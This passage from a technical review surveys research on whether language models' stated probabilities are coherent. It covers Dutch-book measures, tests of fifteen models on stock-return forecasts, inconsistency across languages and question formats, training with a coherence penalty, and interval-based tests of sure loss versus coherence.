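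max over b of min over ω of Σᵢ bᵢ[Eᵢ(ω) − pᵢ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The minimum is the opponent's worst result for a given set of stakes, and the maximum is the best of these worst results across the possible stakes. De Finetti's theorem implies that this guaranteed profit is zero exactly when the stated numbers fit a single probability function.

One of the models gave these probabilities for a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations.

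| Event | Stated probability | Opponent's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buys a third of a unit |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buys a third of a unit |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sells a third of a unit |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. An opponent could buy one unit of each narrow bet for a total of 0.7833 and sell one unit of the wide bet for 0.8167, and the payouts would cancel. Trading a third of a unit of each bet keeps the total stake at 1 and guarantees a profit of about 0.011.

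As with traders who can combine only a few bets, the guaranteed profit equals the gap between the stated prices and the closest consistent ones. Here, raising the first two prices by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 makes them consistent. The guaranteed profit changes if the stakes are capped differently. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), De Bona and Finger proved in 2015 that when each stake is capped separately, the largest sure loss depends on the total change needed to make the prices consistent. With a cap of 1 on each stake, the profit here would be about 0.033, so results from tests with different caps are not directly comparable.

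The size of a violation is more informative than whether there is one. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checks groups of related probability estimates against four constraints. At most 0.21% of the groups satisfy all four exactly, but most would satisfy them after a modest adjustment.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar tested models on 100 stock-days, using two stocks on each of 50 trading dates from August to December 2025. They showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked how likely the next return was to fall within a given range. They divided returns into four bins, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These bins can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked about each event in a new session, where the model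 had no access to its other answers.

The study tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and collected 365,100 answers across all its experiments. The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. An opponent betting against it could be sure of a mean profit of 0.002067 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six of them. These amounts are small, but rounding can explain at most 0.00005. The least coherent model was Mistral Small 3.2, against which the mean profit was 0.1994, or almost 20 cents for every dollar staked.

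Accuracy varied much less. The models' mean Brier scores (the average squared difference between forecast and result) ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.9143. But coherence does not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster that is certain every stock price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

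Most of their other experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. When they added questions about two stocks jointly, such as whether both returns would fall in particular bins, the mean profit rose by 0.00244. Adding events can never lower the measure, so part of that rise might come from asking more questions. They therefore also compared sets that each had eight events. In some sets, the joint events added up to one of the single-stock events, which gave the model one more equation to satisfy. The mean profit was 0.00097 higher for these sets than for sets without that equation, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

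Irrelevant remarks also made the forecasts less coherent. The profit rose when the prompt mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70%. It rose most, up to about tenfold, when the user said their gut feeling was "around 70%" or when they said they felt optimistic. A user's optimism might be evidence about the stock, but a model that treated it as such should still have revised all 14 probabilities consistently. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

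### Prices from separate conversations

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single query, the profit fell almost to zero. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They built 30 scenarios from forecasting questions about politics, economics, technology and society, and tested three rules:

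- The probabilities of exclusive events that cover every possibility add up to 1.
- An event is never more probable than another event that it guarantees.
- Two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a scenario were asked in one conversation, Gemini broke them in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of the 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but have no set of beliefs that persists between conversations.

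They also tested whether models update correctly within a conversation. In one task, the model had to identify a fictional protein from experimental results, and the prompt gave every probability needed to apply Bayes's rule. With reasoning turned off, the models soon departed from the correct answer. With reasoning turned on, newer models came close to it in a simple version of the task. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well once it could run code. These tests measure distance from Bayes's rule, not the guaranteed loss from inconsistent revision that Reason and colleagues calculate.

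Whether inconsistency between conversations is a fault depends on who has to honour the prices. If each conversation is a separate agent, an opponent can profit by trading with two of them even though neither has made a mistake, as the middleman did with Jack and Jill. But a company that used one model to quote prices to all its customers would have to honour every price, so inconsistent prices could expose it to a sure loss.

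### Different wordings of the same question

Dragonevskiy tested smaller models, with opponents that could combine only a few related statements. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3-3B. Before starting, he wrote down that he would end the research programme if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model. All four medians were below 0.05, so by his own criterion the incoherence within a single question format was negligible.

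He then looked for incoherence elsewhere in the same data. The last two columns of this table compare a yes-or-no question in Russian with a true-or-false question in English about the same statement.

| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit between formats | Statements with a profit above 0.25 between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
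| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

The profit is half the difference between the two prices, so a profit above 0.25 means the model's probabilities for one statement differed by more than 0.5. The largest Qwen model was less consistent than the middle one. It was inconsistent mainly on questions about mountain heights and river lengths, while its answers about capital cities were almost perfectly consistent.

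Dragonevskiy offers a theoretical explanation. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. The first author writes formally 80% of the time, and the second writes informally 80% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one. An opponent can buy a bet on the claim at 0.2 in the informal context and sell it back at 0.8 in the formal one, gaining 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not remove this gap, because predicting the text well requires the gap.

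One could object that the model has made no mistake, since style is evidence about who wrote the text. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that a user's choice of language or format is not evidence about the claim. He also acknowledges that a pattern found after the experiment does not test the theorem, even if it fits.

### Training against an opponent

Dragonevskiy then trained models with a penalty equal to the opponent's guaranteed profit. Before each main experiment, he set criteria for success.

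| Training method | Model and number of runs | Criteria passed | Criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for profit | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 runs | Consistency on negations | Consistency between formats, accuracy |
| Penalty for profit and for inaccurate probabilities | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 10 runs | All | None |
| The same two penalties | Qwen2.5-7B, 4 runs | Consistency on negations | Consistency between formats, accuracy, stability |
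| The same two penalties, with an opponent that learns which bets to make | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4 runs | All | None |

In the first experiment, the median profit from betting on statements and their negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained only to answer factual questions. Accuracy on new facts was also lower, at 78.9% compared with 86.2%. Some runs became coherent in useless ways. A model can be consistent on negations by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme answers that are unrelated to the truth.

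The second experiment added an accuracy penalty for probabilities far from the truth on statements with known answers. With both penalties, the mean profit between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 with neither, and accuracy was slightly higher. In a later comparison, the accuracy penalty alone did not reduce the profit between formats, so the reduction came from the penalty for profit. On negations, however, the accuracy penalty alone reduced the median profit by a factor of about 2.4.

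In the 7B model, inconsistency between formats fell by a factor of 1.9, narrowly missing the required factor of 2. One of its four runs also collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on new facts. In a small follow-up, Dragonevskiy changed the strength of the penalties, and none of four further runs collapsed. This suggests that larger models need different training settings.

### Low incoherence with near-total confidence

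A low profit can also come from overconfidence. Dragonevskiy scored the confidence of each answer from 0 (a probability of 0.5) to 1 (complete certainty). The 7B model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question, and the median profit within a format was close to zero. A model that gives a statement a probability of 1 and its negation a probability of 0 passes the negation test even if the statement is false. Larger models may therefore appear more coherent partly because they are more overconfident. SmolLM3-3B did not show the same uniform confidence, since it was much less confident about fictional statements than about real ones.

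Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found the same problem in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared its confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, after giving it the answer to the first. Answering the whole question correctly requires answering the second step correctly, so confidence in the whole should never exceed confidence in the second step. The confidence the model stated in words broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, a low rate mostly because the stated confidence was near the maximum for both. When they instead measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, it broke the rule on 31.0% of questions.

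Near-total confidence fails some tests, however. When the model gave several different answers to the same question, the sum of its stated confidences differed from 1 by about 5 on average. If the answers cannot all be right, an agent that bet on each of them at those prices would be certain to lose money.

### What a single stated number can test

All of these betting tests use one number as both a buying and a selling price. Filbry and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and *Possibilistic inferential models* calls the condition "easy to overlook". *Revealed Rationality* describes its test as one for "avoiding sure loss", but the test lets the opponent bet in either direction, so it tests probabilistic coherence. When an agent must trade both ways at one price, avoiding sure loss and coherence coincide, so these tests cannot distinguish them.

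All three sets of numbers in this table allow a guaranteed profit against an agent that must both buy and sell at those prices. The results would be different if the numbers were only buying prices.

| Stated numbers | If they are only buying prices |
|---|---|
| 0.60 for an event and 0.50 for its opposite | Sure loss |
| 0.4000 and 0.3833 for the two narrow ranges, 0.8167 for the wide one | Coherent |
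| 0.80 and 0.20 for the same bet in two wordings | No sure loss, but incoherent |

In the last row, an agent that will pay 0.80 for the bet under one description should pay that much under the other, so its price of 0.20 there is too low. These prices avoid sure loss but are not coherent. However, the researchers asked the models for probabilities, not for the most they would pay, so we can't tell from a probability of 0.20 whether the model would refuse to buy the bet at 0.50.

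### A test that uses intervals

One can test for the gap between avoiding sure loss and coherence by asking a model for a buying price and a selling price for each event. Suppose a and b cannot both happen, and the model's prices give the intervals [0.3, 0.5] for a, [0.3, 0.5] for b and [0.5, 0.9] for "a or b". The model avoids sure loss because probabilities of 0.3 for a and 0.3 for b fit all three intervals. But the intervals are incoherent because, as in the running example, the lower bound for "a or b" should be 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

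Linear programming can test for both conditions. With the same intervals for a and b, three different intervals for "a or b" give three different results.

| Interval for "a or b" | Avoids sure loss? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| [0.6, 0.9] | Yes | Yes |
| [0.5, 0.9] | Yes | No, the lower bound should be 0.6 |
| [0.4, 0.5] | No | No |

In the last row, an opponent can sell the model bets on a and b for a total of just under 0.60 and buy "a or b" from it for just over 0.50, for a profit of almost 0.10.

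Replacing each interval with its midpoint can make a model with coherent intervals fail the test. The midpoints in the first row are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.75, which are not additive, so a test of single prices would find a Dutch book against the model.

The prompt should explain that the numbers are the highest price the model would pay for a bet and the lowest price at which it would sell one, because a model might otherwise give a statistical confidence interval. If a lower bound is too low, such as 0.50 for "a or b", the researcher can offer the model that bet at 0.55. Accepting would suggest that the model had not fully worked out its stated price, while refusing would suggest that 0.50 is its real limit. The researcher should also report the widths of the intervals, since a model that always answers [0, 1] passes both tests.

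### Language models that give intervals

Some language models already produce probability intervals. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) train five small add-ons (adapters) for the same base model. Each adapter gives its own probability for an answer, and the lowest and highest of the five become the bounds. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower bound is above the upper bound of every other answer. On multiple-choice questions, it committed 73% to 91% of the time and was right in 89% to 98% of those cases.

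These bounds are coherent by construction, because each is the minimum or maximum over a set of probability functions. Running the interval test on this system, with bounds for "a or b" calculated the same way, would therefore check the method's arithmetic and give little evidence about whether a language model can state coherent prices itself.

*Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the test by asking a model for a lower and an upper probability for each possible answer to a question. The prompt includes the rule that the lower probabilities must not add up to more than 1, and a program repeats the request until their sum is at most 1. If exactly one answer is correct, this prevents the model from losing for certain by buying a bet on every answer. But the final intervals can't show how often the model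 would have broken the rule without the instruction and the repeated requests. The program does not check that the upper probabilities add up to at least 1, so a model could still lose for certain by selling a bet on every answer.

The rule about lower probabilities is also too strict when several answers can be correct. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, where "England" and "Wales" are both correct. If bets on both answers pay out, an agent can offer almost the full payout for each without risking a sure loss.

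Their method elicits probabilities only for single answers, never for "a or b". One could still use such intervals to look for incoherence. Suppose exactly one of three answers is correct, and a model gives intervals of [0.3, 0.4], [0.3, 0.4] and [0.1, 0.9]. The lower bounds add up to 0.7 and the upper bounds to 1.7, so the model avoids sure loss. But the first two answers have a total probability between 0.6 and 0.8, so the third must be between 0.2 and 0.4, and the model's interval for it is too wide at both ends.

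Dragonevskiy states the conditions for both tests on intervals but leaves experiments for later work. No published study appears to have run both tests on intervals that a language model itself states, so it remains unknown how often such intervals avoid sure loss but are incoherent.
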